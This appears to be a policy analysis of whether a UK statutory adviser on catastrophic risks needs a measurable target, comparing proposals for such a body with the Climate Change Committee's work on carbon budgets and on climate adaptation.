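# Independent oversight of catastrophic risk without a measurable target

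## Why an adviser on extreme risks may need a number

An independent statutory adviser is a body set up by law to advise a government and assess its record, with no power to give it orders. Two well-known British examples are the Climate Change Committee, which measures greenhouse gas emissions against legal limits called carbon budgets, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which judges whether the public finances are on course to meet the government's fiscal rules. Each works with an anchor, an agreed number that an adviser can use to show whether a government is on course. The shortfall is the measured gap between the anchor and what the government has achieved or looks set to achieve.

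Extreme risks are rare or unprecedented events that would do harm on a national or global scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Since 2021 a parliamentary committee, a think tank and a public inquiry have each suggested that the UK needs an outside body to monitor how well its government prepares for such events. That body would have no agreed number to use. How much this matters depends on how advisers get governments to follow their advice.

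### Comply-or-explain

Ministers decide whether to follow an adviser's recommendations, but a law can require them to respond so that they don't ignore the advice altogether. Under comply-or-explain, the government must either follow a recommendation or give public reasons for not following it. The phrase comes from British company codes of the 1990s, which required listed companies to tell their shareholders why they had departed from a provision. Some laws require only that the government publish a response.

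Suppose an adviser recommends a six-month stockpile of protective equipment for hospitals. If the law only requires a minister to respond, the minister can satisfy it by writing that the government welcomes the recommendation and will keep the matter under review. Under a comply-or-explain rule, that reply would be a breach, because the minister has neither built the stockpile nor given a reason for not building it. The minister would have to argue, for example, that three months is enough or that the money would do more good elsewhere, and critics could then challenge that argument.

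Even the stronger duty leaves the quality of the explanation to the minister. Any penalty for a bad explanation comes from its audience, as when shareholders who dislike a company's reasons sell their shares. A government's audience is Parliament, the press and voters, who need some way of telling a bad reason from a good one.

### The proposals and the replies

The oldest and most detailed proposal appears in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. The committee heard from 85 witnesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, and many of them called for a body within government that could independently challenge the government's risk assessments and press it to act. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, proposed a statutory body that would "communicate that aggressively with the media, stir it up politically", and hold ministers to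 account every year on whether they had acted on its recommendations.

The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The Office would be a non-departmental body, though the recommendation does not mention legislation. It would analyse and audit the country's preparedness, commission research, and keep a library of lessons from past exercises and emergencies. It would also set the resilience standards against which it audited the government. This would put it in a weaker position than the Climate Change Committee, because ministers who missed a standard could reply that they had never agreed to it. The proposal did include one number for ministers to adopt, a target for resilience spending based on the capabilities the Office thought necessary. Spending is easy to observe, but a country could meet the target by spending on the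 wrong things.

In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the principles of stronger accountability and investment in resilience. They promised "further consideration" of the Office once other reviews had finished, but did not commit to the spending target. Their one substantive worry was that a new structure might make the people most responsible for managing each risk less accountable.

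The Institute for Government's *Managing extreme risks*, published four months later, found that the government generally assessed its preparedness only when a crisis struck. The think tank called for a "three lines of defence" model, borrowed from the private sector. Dunton (2022), in *Government needs 'fundamental culture change' to risk management after Covid*, reported that departments would manage their own risks, a stronger Cabinet Office unit would hold them to account, and Parliament and the National Audit Office would audit the result. The Institute asked the government only to consider a new external body "along the lines of the Climate Change Committee and OBR", which would in effect be a fourth line. The comparison is natural, but it leaves open what the new body would use in place of the carbon budget or the fiscal rule.

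The third proposal carried the most authority. It came from Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose *Module 1 Report* on preparedness made ten recommendations in July 2024. In a statement on the report, Hallett listed Recommendation 10, an independent statutory body, "lastly and most importantly". The body would give strategic advice to the UK and devolved governments, consult the voluntary sector and directors of public health about vulnerable people, assess the state of preparedness, and recommend what capacity the country needs. Hallett wanted an interim version running within 12 months, ahead of legislation.

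Recommendation 10 contains no comply-or-explain duty, and nothing in its text obliges ministers to answer the new body at all. The closest provision is in Recommendation 8, which asks each government to report to its legislature at least every three years on the recommendations made to it and whether it has accepted or rejected them. That alone would require a government only to respond. Recommendation 8 also calls for a cost-benefit analysis of living with each risk versus acting on it, which would come closer to giving reasons. But that analysis needs a probability for the catastrophe, so explaining a decision this way would also require the missing number.

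The UK Government (2025) replied that independent strategic advice and assessment was "an essential component" of a good system, that ministers would always remain accountable for policy and resources, and that it would spend more time finding the right solution. It pointed to eight standing expert groups, each with an independent chair, that would challenge its risk assessments, but it did not commit to a statutory body. On Recommendation 8, it promised to keep an existing annual statement to Parliament but did not take up the list of accepted and rejected recommendations. Markson (2025) reported the reply under the headline *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The reply commits ministers to little, even though the pandemic was still fresh in memory when the government gave it.

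An interim body was due in July 2025 under Hallett's timetable. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) progress update describes a pilot led by the UK Government in December 2025, in which outside experts carried out a structured review and wrote a report with recommendations. In January 2026 the governments were still consulting each other. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) implementation report, from July, keeps the existing model, in which one lead department owns each risk and panels of experts review its assessment. Its first objective is for the government itself to assess continuously how resilient the UK is. In a speech carried by Westminster Brief, a peer has also asked for an arm's-length body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee" to judge whether progress was adequate.

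In November 2026, a second House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, published *Are we ready?*, which calls the government complacent and the country underprepared. It asks for a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at the top rank of the civil service, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister. Neither its summary nor the list of key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) includes an independent statutory adviser. Both do, however, call for ways to measure preparedness. The committee wants a single national strategy with "measurable objectives". It also wants the government to publish how the UK performs against seven baselines for civil preparedness that NATO members adopted in 2016 and to explain how it will close any gaps, which amounts to a small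 duty to explain measured shortfalls.

Some parliamentarians think another body is the wrong remedy. In Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry Debate* (2025), one speaker argues that resilience comes from strong leadership and clear accountability, and that handing responsibility to a statutory body will not produce it. Ministers had raised much the same worry in 2022. The objection is weak against a body that only advises, because ministers keep every decision and all of the blame. It is stronger against some of the wording in use. Hallett's statement refers to a body "responsible for whole system preparedness and response", which sounds like much more than advice.

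### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that such an adviser needs a number runs as follows.

1. An adviser cannot compel ministers, so it relies on embarrassing them.
2. Embarrassment needs a shortfall that outsiders can see.
3. A shortfall needs an anchor.
4. Rare catastrophes supply no anchor.
5. So ministers can explain away advice about them at little cost.

None of the proposals sets out the argument in this form, but evidence to the 2021 House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee contains several parts of it. Letwin's plan to stir up the media is nearly identical to step 1. Written evidence from the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who work on risk communication at Cambridge, supports the claim that governments lose little by failing to act. They said that any one major risk is unlikely to strike during a given government's term, so no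 government has an incentive to prepare, and that the public may see preparation for a disaster that never comes as waste.

Their point also suggests that ministers may neglect extreme risks because the benefits of preparing fall outside their time in office. If so, they would neglect these risks even if an adviser had a perfect number. A lack of incentive and a lack of measurement would lead to much the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the neglect alone which is to blame, though comparison with other fields can help.

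An adviser by definition cannot compel a government to act, but it probably has more than embarrassment to work with. Courts can enforce a target once it is in law, investors can punish a government that its fiscal watchdog criticises, and officials can be persuaded in private. In *Three lines of defence*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed to the 2021 committee a design that relies on private persuasion. A legally independent National Extreme Risks Institute, with 13 staff and a budget of about £1 million a year, would send its audits and advice to a new Deputy National Security Adviser senior enough to get departments to comply. The scheme makes almost no use of publicity and depends on that one official's influence.

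Carbon budgets and fiscal rules test whether a numerical anchor makes a miss politically damaging, and what happens when the government can rewrite the anchor. The steps most open to doubt are that embarrassment depends on a visible shortfall and that a visible shortfall depends on a number. The best test of them is climate adaptation, where the Climate Change Committee advises the same government without a numerical target. Financial stability offers another, since it has a comply-or-explain duty but no single target. If governments follow advice in those fields about as often as they do on emissions, those two steps fail, whatever is true of pandemics. Rare catastrophes can sometimes supply an anchor, since regulators of nuclear reactors and planners of flood and asteroid defences have produced numbers for events they have rarely or never seen, but pandemic, AI and nuclear risk are harder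 cases.

### Why counting disasters does not work

The obvious target for a government is the yearly probability of a disaster. When disasters are rare, the record contains too little information for an adviser to check whether the government has brought that probability below a promised level.

If an event has the same probability p every year, independently of other years, the chance of n years passing without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% standard, the largest p still compatible with n quiet years is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 quiet years, the yearly probability could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 a year takes about 300 quiet years. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that 81-year record alone is compatible with any yearly probability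 up to about 3.7%. For a hazard that has existed for only five years, the approximation is too rough, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 45% a year.

An adviser would mostly want to know whether the government has made things better. Suppose a programme of preparation cuts a yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, which would be a very large achievement. A five-year parliament would pass without the event 95% of the time at the old risk and 97.5% of the time at the new one. After a term without the event, voters could not tell whether the government had halved the risk or done nothing.

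It would take about 2,000 years of observation to tell the old risk from one half as large, using a test that wrongly indicates an improvement no more than 5% of the time and detects a real halving 80% of the time. Over that period, the old risk would produce 20 events on average and the new one 10. An adviser who announced success after seeing 12 or fewer events would be wrong about 4% of the time if nothing had changed, and would detect a real halving about 79% of the time. With much less than 2,000 years, the two ranges of likely counts overlap too much to meet those error limits.

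The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant throughout the count. That is optimistic, because the technology behind an engineered virus or an AI system will change over 20 years, let alone 2,000.

Analysts can work around the lack of observations by studying smaller and more frequent events, such as local outbreaks or near misses, by calculating the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of its components, or by asking experts. Each method replaces the missing observations with an assumption, for instance that small and large outbreaks have the same causes. The result is a risk estimate, a probability calculated from a model or given by experts. Ord gave the committee several, including 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity would never recover) from an engineered pandemic within the next hundred years, and 1 in 10 for one from AI. The pandemic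 figure is equivalent to roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, and ruling out a higher rate by counting would take about 9,000 years without such a catastrophe. Ord called the figures rough personal estimates with which other experts would differ. They may still be the best available guide to priorities, but a minister who wanted to dismiss them could cite an expert who disagrees.

Official estimates can also be badly wrong without anyone being able to show it at the time. The 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment, estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths, and the error became clear only with Covid-19.

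### Five tests of an anchor

A number can exist without being of any use to an adviser. Five tests follow from the argument above.

1. Someone can observe the number, or calculate it by an accepted method.
2. Readings are frequent.
3. An agreed level counts as failure.
4. The government's actions move it.
5. It has validity, the degree to which a better score means a lower risk.

The government's classified National Security Risk Assessment gives each risk a likelihood and an impact, but outsiders cannot use these scores to embarrass a minister because they are not allowed to see them. The 2021 committee read one version in confidence and concluded that much of the content did not need to be secret. The public register now includes more information than it did then.

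Agreeing on a level of failure is hard. Large organisations usually set a "risk appetite", the amount of risk they will accept before they step in. Adam Marshall, a former head of the British Chambers of Commerce, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that government tends instead to talk of managing and eliminating risk. The reluctance is understandable, since a minister who set a figure would have to say in public what chance of a catastrophe the country should accept. The government's influence also varies from risk to risk. A British minister can do a lot about how quickly hospitals respond to a new virus, but little about whether two other nuclear powers go to war.

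It is hard to find a measure of catastrophic risk that is both valid and frequently updated. Deaths in catastrophes are a valid measure because they are the harm itself, but they occur once in a generation or not at all. An adviser can count laboratories and emergency plans every year, but more of them may not mean less risk. These counts can also be gamed, meaning that someone improves the number without reducing the risk.

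| Kind of measure | What it measures | Likely weakness for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome target | The harm, or a quantity that causes it, such as deaths or emissions | Readings too rare, unless a measurable cause stands in for the harm |
| Capacity indicator | What a country has in place, such as laboratories, plans or stockpiles | Validity; gaming |
| Performance target | How fast or how well a system acts when tested, such as days taken to detect an outbreak | The test may not resemble the real event |
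| Risk estimate | The probability of a harmful event, from a model or from experts | No accepted method |

A risk limit is the highest risk estimate that a law, a regulator or a company allows. It supplies the agreed level of failure but does not resolve disputes over the estimate.

Britain already has two measures that do well on the easier tests. One is a count of recommendations carried out. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page links to a public dashboard that tracks them, last updated in November 2026. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* independently grades progress on the same recommendations, from "on track" to "rejected", because the families believe that too little pressure on ministers is partly why so few inquiry recommendations take effect. Anyone can read the grades, ministers can change them by acting,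 and a grade such as "rejected" is easy to understand. But a perfect score would show only that the government had done what an inquiry into the last pandemic asked, which would reduce deaths in the next one only if the inquiry had asked for the right things.

The other is NATO's set of baselines, which cover areas such as energy, food and water, transport and the handling of mass casualties. Most are capacity indicators. A country that meets them will probably cope better with many kinds of disruption, including a new virus. But they have almost no bearing on the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe or that a nuclear war begins.

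## UK carbon budgets: a legal limit the adviser can measure against

A carbon budget caps UK emissions over five years. It does well on all five tests of an anchor, probably better than any other number available to a British adviser, so it is a good case for seeing how much of an adviser's influence comes from having a number.

### From the 2050 target to the yearly report

By law, the UK must reach net zero by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a minister must set a budget for every five-year period since 2008 and ensure that the country's net emissions stay within it. The Act's official notes explain that the minister must set each budget at least 11½ years before it starts, to give certainty about what is coming. The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042, so it had to become law by the end of June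 2026.

The Climate Change Committee recommends a level for each budget, ministers propose one, and Parliament votes on it. Ministers who depart from the recommended level must publish their reasons. Section 3 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* contains the same rule for changes to the 2050 target. This comply-or-explain duty covers the number, but not the committee's advice on how to stay within it. The committee reports to Parliament on progress each year, and the government only has to respond.

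The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) shows how little a response can commit ministers to. The committee had asked for a comprehensive programme to decarbonise public buildings. Ministers replied that they were putting solar panels on schools and hospitals, that existing grants would run until 2027/28, and that they were still considering how best to support the public sector. They didn't promise the programme or explain why not. They said they would set out plans to make electricity cheaper "in due course". They were much more precise about the seventh carbon budget, which they promised to set by June 2026 "in line with our statutory duties".

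Under section 19 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a government that exceeds a carbon budget must report on how it will compensate for the excess. It pays no fine, but it may also face a court challenge, and judges have twice ruled a government's emissions plans unlawful.

### A worked shortfall

The UK's sixth carbon budget limits emissions from 2033 to 2037 to 965 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The government's plan projects emissions of 963 Mt, which would meet the budget with 2 Mt to spare.

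The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) tests whether that projection is believable. The committee estimates what emissions would be without the policies under assessment, calculates the cuts needed to bring that figure down to the budget, and grades the plans for making each cut. It calls a plan credible if the funding and timetable are in place, or if progress so far gives strong confidence. The other grades are "some risks", "significant risks" and "insufficient plans".

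| Sixth carbon budget | Mt a year, on average |
|---|---|
| Emissions without the policies under assessment | 457 |
| Level the budget allows | 193 |
| Cuts required | 264 |
| Cuts covered by credible plans or plans with some risks | 163 |
| Shortfall | 101 |

The committee more or less trusts the plans for about 62% of the required cuts. Over five years the shortfall is roughly 500 Mt, more than half the budget. Part of the problem is that the government relies on engineered removals, industrial processes that take carbon dioxide out of the air, to absorb 17.4 Mt a year by then. The industry barely exists, and the committee puts 94% of those removals in its two worst grades.

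Nobody can observe emissions in 2035 yet, so this shortfall is an estimate in tonnes based on judgements. Measured emissions look much better for the government. The fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027, leaves 413 Mt a year for its last two years, and emissions in 2025 were 11% below that. The only bad news is in the forecast, which depends on people who can assess a national plan line by line. The report's acknowledgements list about 70 people who prepared it, compared with the 13 staff in Ord's plan for an extreme risks institute.

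An adviser on pandemics could grade the government's plans in the same way, but it could not add up the grades, because a stockpile of masks and a faster laboratory have no common unit. It would also have no overall target from which to calculate a shortfall.

### Why tonnes work

Officials estimate UK emissions every year by an accepted method, and in recent years the early figures have been within 2% of the final ones. Parliament has set the level of emissions that counts as failure. Government policy also clearly affects emissions. Those from electricity supply are 82% lower than in 2008, largely because coal has gone and renewables have grown.

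A common unit also changes what happens when ministers reject advice. The Climate Change Committee says it welcomes policies different from the ones it recommends, provided they cut emissions by as much. Holder, in *'We have to be realistic'*, reported a government taking roughly this approach. It rejected recommendations "that force families to make costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles" but insisted that the UK could still meet all its climate targets. Outsiders could check that claim, because the government would have to find the same cuts elsewhere. A minister who says that three months of protective equipment is enough makes no comparable commitment for outsiders to check.

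Unlike most indicators, the number also closely tracks the harm it is meant to limit. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming rises roughly in line with the total ever emitted, and a tonne adds about the same warming whoever emits it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C.

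### Measuring a cause of harm

A carbon budget does not measure the risk of a climate catastrophe. If all the gases are treated as carbon dioxide, the same 0.45°C estimate implies that emitting the entire sixth budget would warm the world by about 0.0004°C. The UK produces less than 1% of global emissions. It met its first three budgets, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry still reached a record 38.9 billion tonnes in 2025. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero accepts in *UK Government position on COP31 Outcome* (2026) that warming is set to pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris climate agreement.

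The budget also leaves out the chance that a given amount of carbon dioxide will do far more harm than expected. The UN panel's likely range for the warming from 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27°C to 0.63°C, and "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure is outside that range. Someone worried mainly about extreme warming or the collapse of an ice sheet cares most about the top of the range and beyond. If scientists discovered that the climate was much more sensitive than they had thought, the estimated risk of catastrophe would jump, but the UK's progress towards meeting its carbon budget would not change.

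The carbon budget is practical because Parliament only had to agree that emissions cause the harm and that the UK should emit less. It did not have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, or on what probability it would accept. For other extreme risks, an adviser could look for a cause that can be counted and whose total drives the harm, instead of seeking an agreed probability. Climate change is an unusually easy case because the harm builds up from billions of small contributions. Where a single accident or decision could cause the whole disaster, a falling total may be much weaker evidence that the danger has fallen.

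### Ways to meet the budget without the intended progress

Emissions can fall for reasons that have little to do with climate policy. The recession after the 2008 financial crisis helped the UK meet its first carbon budget. In 2025 national emissions fell by 7.3 Mt. The committee attributes a 3.2 Mt drop in iron and steel emissions, equal to 44% of the national fall, to the closure of the blast furnaces at Port Talbot. An electric furnace should replace them by late 2027, so this closure is at least a step in the plan. Emissions from buildings fell by 1.2 Mt, but heat pumps fitted in existing homes saved only about 0.1 Mt of that, and the committee suspects that high energy prices led people to heat their homes less.

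Accounting changes matter most when the margin is small. Statisticians revise the emissions record every year, including the figures for 1990. After the latest revision, the government's plan narrowly missed a 2035 pledge that it had previously met, even though policy had not changed. The 2 Mt margin on the sixth budget is 0.2% of the total, so a small revision could turn a pass into a failure or the reverse.

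Ministers can also loosen the legal limit by carrying unused tonnes from one budget into the next, after consulting the devolved governments and taking the committee's advice into account. The government projects that the UK will emit 162 Mt less than the fourth budget allows and 321 Mt less than the fifth. If ministers carried all of that forward, the sixth budget would grow from 965 Mt to 1,448 Mt. The plans that the committee rates as credible or subject to some risks would bring emissions down to about 1,465 Mt, so nearly the whole shortfall would disappear without further cuts. That is an extreme case, and the committee wants the UK to beat the earlier budgets because Parliament set them before it adopted net zero.

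Imports are a bigger gap. The budgets cover only emissions produced within the UK, which have fallen by 42% since 2008, including the UK's share of international flights and shipping. Emissions from making the goods it imports had barely changed by 2022. If a British factory closes and its customers buy from abroad instead, the UK gets closer to its target even though global emissions may not fall. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) listed this offshoring of emissions among the subjects MPs were likely to raise with the Climate Change Committee in September.

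### Where the committee's influence comes from

The committee has a legal target, a large expert staff and a reputation built over nearly two decades, so it is hard to tell which of them ministers respond to. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) combined interviews with an analysis of parliamentary debates and found that politicians across the main parties used the committee as a trusted source of information. This suggests that its standing matters as well as the target. But the committee earned much of that standing through its work on carbon budgets, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

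The Climate Change Committee's own work offers a slightly more informative comparison. Besides the carbon budgets, the UK has pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions to at least 68% below their 1990 level by 2030. The committee measures progress towards both in the same unit and the same report, but the law requires a plan for meeting the budgets and not for meeting the pledge. The government's plan would keep emissions just under the sixth carbon budget. It would miss the 2030 pledge by 26 Mt, although ministers say they are committed to it. The committee puts that shortfall at 64 Mt when it excludes the plans it doubts.

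A visible shortfall and a respected adviser were not enough to make the government close the gap in the pledge as well, so legal force seems to add something that publicity does not. The comparison is imperfect because the pledge is due in 2030, much sooner than the budget period of 2033 to 2037, which leaves less time for optimistic assumptions to prove right. The law may also have secured only a plan that adds up on paper. The government meets the sixth budget largely through measures that the committee rates as risky or insufficient, as one would expect from officials who had to reach a fixed total and filled the gap with whatever was available.

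The legal target also does not ensure that the government adopts most of the committee's advice. The committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK Government in 2025. A year later, it found good progress on 8, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and no progress on 4, and judged one too early to score. So with a legal target, annual measurements and a large staff, the committee saw reasonable progress on about half of its recommendations. This is the rate to compare with progress on its recommendations for adapting to climate change, where it has no such target.

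Critics think that the committee already has too much influence. An unelected body recommends the number and then judges the government against it, and ministers have to explain themselves only if they want a different number. The budgets also constrain future governments. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. Parliament votes on every budget and can change the law at any time, which weakens the complaint about democracy. But critics have a point when they say the process favours the committee's figure. Ministers adopted its recommendation of 535 Mt for the seventh budget, and Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reported that the budget passed the Commons comfortably with support from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens, against Conservative and Reform opposition.

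*Zero sum game* (2026), a report by MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, concludes that the political consensus behind British climate policy has broken down. It blames a gas price shock and the cost of living, and says politicians are now stuck in "a stale debate" about the cost and feasibility of an emissions target while neglecting the wider benefits of clean energy. A target meant to anchor policy can apparently become the thing people argue about. The carbon budgets have so far survived that argument because abolishing them would take an Act of Parliament, whereas a chancellor can replace a fiscal rule much more easily.

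## UK climate adaptation: the same committee without a numerical target

Climate adaptation means preparing for the heat, floods, drought and rising seas that climate change brings, rather than cutting the emissions that cause it. It is the closest available comparison with carbon budgets because the same Act covers both, the same committee advises on both, and ministers have the same duty to respond to the committee's reports. But the Act sets a numerical target only for emissions. If that target gives the committee most of its influence, ministers should be noticeably slower to act on adaptation than on emissions.

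The Act requires the government to assess the UK's climate change risks every five years and then publish a National Adaptation Programme, with objectives, policies for meeting them, and timescales for introducing those policies. The Climate Change Committee advises on the risk assessment and reports every two years on the programme's progress. The current programme, the third, runs from 2023 to 2028.

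### Two responses on the same day

On 29 October 2025 ministers responded to the committee's latest reports on emissions and adaptation. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee Progress in Reducing Emissions* (2025) covers 43 recommendations to central government, and the UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025) covers 59. Neither document labels any recommendation as accepted or rejected, so counting acceptances would mean guessing what "we will consider" commits the government to.

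Replies that give a date for a future step are easier to count, as are replies that give a deadline for a numerical result other than an amount of money. Some replies are borderline, so either count could be a few higher or lower.

| | Emissions | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to central government | 43 | 59 |
| Replies labelled as accepting or rejecting | 0 | 0 |
| Replies that date a future step | about 15 | about 20 |
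| Replies with a numerical result and a deadline | about 10 | 3 |

Roughly a third of the replies on emissions and a third of those on adaptation contain a date, but the adaptation replies are much vaguer about results. In the emissions replies, ministers wrote that 80% of new cars and 70% of new vans must be zero-emission by 2030, and that England must halve its residual waste by the end of 2042. The three numbers in the adaptation replies are 10.4 million smart water meters by 2030, flood spending to 2036 that should benefit nearly 900,000 properties, and a goal of managing 30% of England's land by 2030 in a way that responds to climate risks. The flood figure is a projection, so ministers would not break a promise if it turned out to be wrong.

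Most of the emissions numbers were government policy before the committee reported, so the table is weak evidence that ministers deferred more to its advice on emissions. It is better evidence of how much more an outsider could check on emissions than on adaptation. The emissions response also ends with tables of yearly statistics, including total emissions by sector. The only table in the adaptation response shows how many English properties are at risk of flooding, a number that could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. The table does not include a target. The committee had asked ministers to set one, and they replied that they were "exploring" a long-term target. By contrast, they had named the month for setting the seventh carbon budget, which had a legal deadline.

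Outright refusals are rare in both documents. The committee wanted a rule that every heating system installed after 2035 must be low-carbon, and ministers answered that restricting consumers was not their focus. The clearest refusal on adaptation came when the committee asked for a national count of customers who take up water-saving measures. The UK government declined because it already tracks leakage and consumption, and because households may never use the devices they receive.

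That is a good explanation, and ministers gave it although no comply-or-explain duty required them to. They pointed out that the proposed indicator had poor validity and that they had a better one, which they could do because someone already measures water use. On heat in care homes or the resilience of telephone networks, they often have no better number to offer, and their replies tend to list programmes instead.

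### The committee's grades

Without official targets, the Climate Change Committee writes its own description of a well-prepared country and grades progress towards it. *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) gives each of 46 outcomes, such as "buildings do not overheat", one grade for delivery on the ground and another for policies and plans.

| Grade for delivery, 2025 | Outcomes |
|---|---|
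| Good | 0 |
| Partial | 6 |
| Limited | 19 |
| Insufficient | 12 |
| Unable to evaluate | 9 |

The vast majority of the grades had not changed since 2023. The committee's emissions grades look far better, with good or moderate progress on 21 of 43 recommendations within a year, but they measure something different. A department can make good progress on a recommendation by passing a regulation, whereas "buildings do not overheat" describes the condition of millions of homes and would take decades to achieve under any government.

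A like-for-like comparison would need grades for the adaptation recommendations. The next adaptation report is not due until 2027, and it may not include those grades. The Climate Change Committee (2026) says in its monitoring framework that it follows up the recommendations the government has accepted, and ministers have not said which ones those are.

The nine outcomes that the committee could not evaluate are arguably a bigger problem for it than the twelve it graded insufficient, because ministers have very little to answer when an adviser says that the data do not exist. These nine include the overheating of buildings, the vulnerability of telecoms equipment, and disruption to food imports. For nearly all the other outcomes, the committee had some data, but the government had not said what level each indicator needed to reach. The grades therefore rest on the committee's own view of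 what is enough, and a minister can disagree with that view without having missed a target.

The grades still produced an embarrassing headline that any newspaper reader can understand, "Not a single outcome scored as good". This suggests that an adviser can embarrass ministers without a numerical shortfall. However, the grades are easier to dismiss without an agreed pass mark.

### Asking for measurable goals

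The committee has known about this weakness since at least 2017. *Friends of the Earth & Ors v Secretary of State* (Chamberlain, 2024), a High Court ruling on the third programme, sets out the history. In 2017 the committee advised that the government needed more focused priorities and "specific and measurable objectives". The second programme followed in 2018. In January 2022 ministers said they wanted the third to have a clear set of objectives with "measurable metrics, timelines and progress indicators".

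The programme ministers published in July 2023 covered 61 risks and opportunities, but many of its goals were very general. For coastal communities, the goal was to "improve the nation's resilience to future flood and coastal erosion risks". Almost any new sea wall would count as progress towards that, and it is hard to say how much flooding would show that ministers had failed. For the health service, the goal was to minimise the impact of climate change on the quality and timeliness of care.

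The claimants and the government disagreed about how the metrics were lost, and the judge did not need to decide who was right. The claimants said that at least a third of the plans departments submitted were inadequate at some stage, mainly because they lacked measurable ways of reducing risk, and that officials then dropped indicators for individual risks. The government denied dropping them and said the work had gone into an annex on monitoring.

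In March 2024 the committee reported that the programme had "no measurable goals or specific outcomes for any sector" and made progress on only about 40% of the short-term actions needed on urgent risks. It added that the lack of a measurable vision would hinder any clear assessment of progress, including its own.

### Why the High Court did not require a number

Friends of the Earth and two individuals, Kevin Jordan and Doug Paulley, asked the court to find the programme unlawful. The local authority demolished Jordan's home on the Norfolk coast after a storm in late 2023. Paulley, a wheelchair user whose health makes extreme heat dangerous, lives in a care home and had to pay for his own air conditioning.

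They had some reason for optimism, because judges had twice struck down plans for meeting carbon budgets. In 2022, Mr Justice Holgate held that ministers did not have to quantify the emissions every policy would save. But he found that they had not properly considered delivery risk, the chance that a policy would achieve less than they expected, as the law required. Mr Justice Sheldon found the replacement plan unlawful in 2024.

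The claimants' barrister argued that "objectives" in the Act means specific and measurable outcomes, because the public can only see whether ministers have met a target if it is quantifiable. He also argued that ministers had to examine delivery risk for adaptation policies just as they did for carbon plans. The government's barrister replied that ministers may choose how specific to be and that the analogy with carbon plans was false. He added that the objectives are not binding, so ministers would not breach any duty by failing to achieve one.

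Chamberlain rejected both of the claimants' arguments. On the meaning of "objectives", his reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. The 2050 emissions target is legally unusual. It is a single, precise benchmark, in line with the UK's international commitments, and the duties on carbon budgets all hang from it.
2. Adaptation has no such benchmark, and it would be very difficult to devise one. One place mainly faces floods and another drought, and the priorities change over time.
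3. The Act therefore asks only for objectives that "address" the risks, which does not mean eliminating or minimising them.
4. How ambitious an objective is and how specific it is are separate matters, so the Act could in principle have demanded precision without demanding ambition. But any such demand would have to come from its wording, and the timescales it mentions are for introducing policies, not for achieving objectives.
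5. In ordinary English an objective can be vague. Someone worried about heart disease might aim to run 5 km in under 25 minutes, or just to get fitter, and both are objectives.

The judge concluded that if an objective is too weak, the remedy is for the committee to say so in public and for the minister to answer to Parliament. Choices about adaptation involve spending and political priorities, which courts normally leave to politicians. Mr Justice Bourne had gone further in a 2021 case, saying that the committee's criticism of ministers showed the Act working as Parliament intended. The committee's reports therefore did little to help the claimants, because the judges treated the existence of an official critic as a reason for the court not to intervene.

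On delivery risk, Chamberlain agreed up to a point that the two parts of the Act are alike, since both require policies directed at an aim. But the carbon rulings depended on "hard-edged obligations" to meet quantified budgets, which the adaptation part of the Act does not impose. Ministers preparing an adaptation programme had to consider delivery risk only as far as was rational. He called this a low hurdle and found that they had cleared it. He did not need to adopt the government's argument that missing an objective would break no law.

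The judge added that if the minister had chosen specific and quantifiable objectives, "rationality would dictate the same emphasis on delivery risk" as for carbon plans. A minister who promises that no classroom will exceed 25°C would then have to show that somebody considered whether the policies would work, while one who promises only to improve resilience is fairly safe in court. The judge's remark matters more for the design of an adviser than the result of the case does, because it gives government lawyers a reason to prefer vague goals. It was hypothetical, though, and a later judge could disagree.

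The only breach he found on these points of domestic law was that ministers had broken equality law by publishing the programme without properly considering how it would affect disabled people and other protected groups. They had since assessed those effects and left the programme unchanged, so he saw no use in making them do it again.

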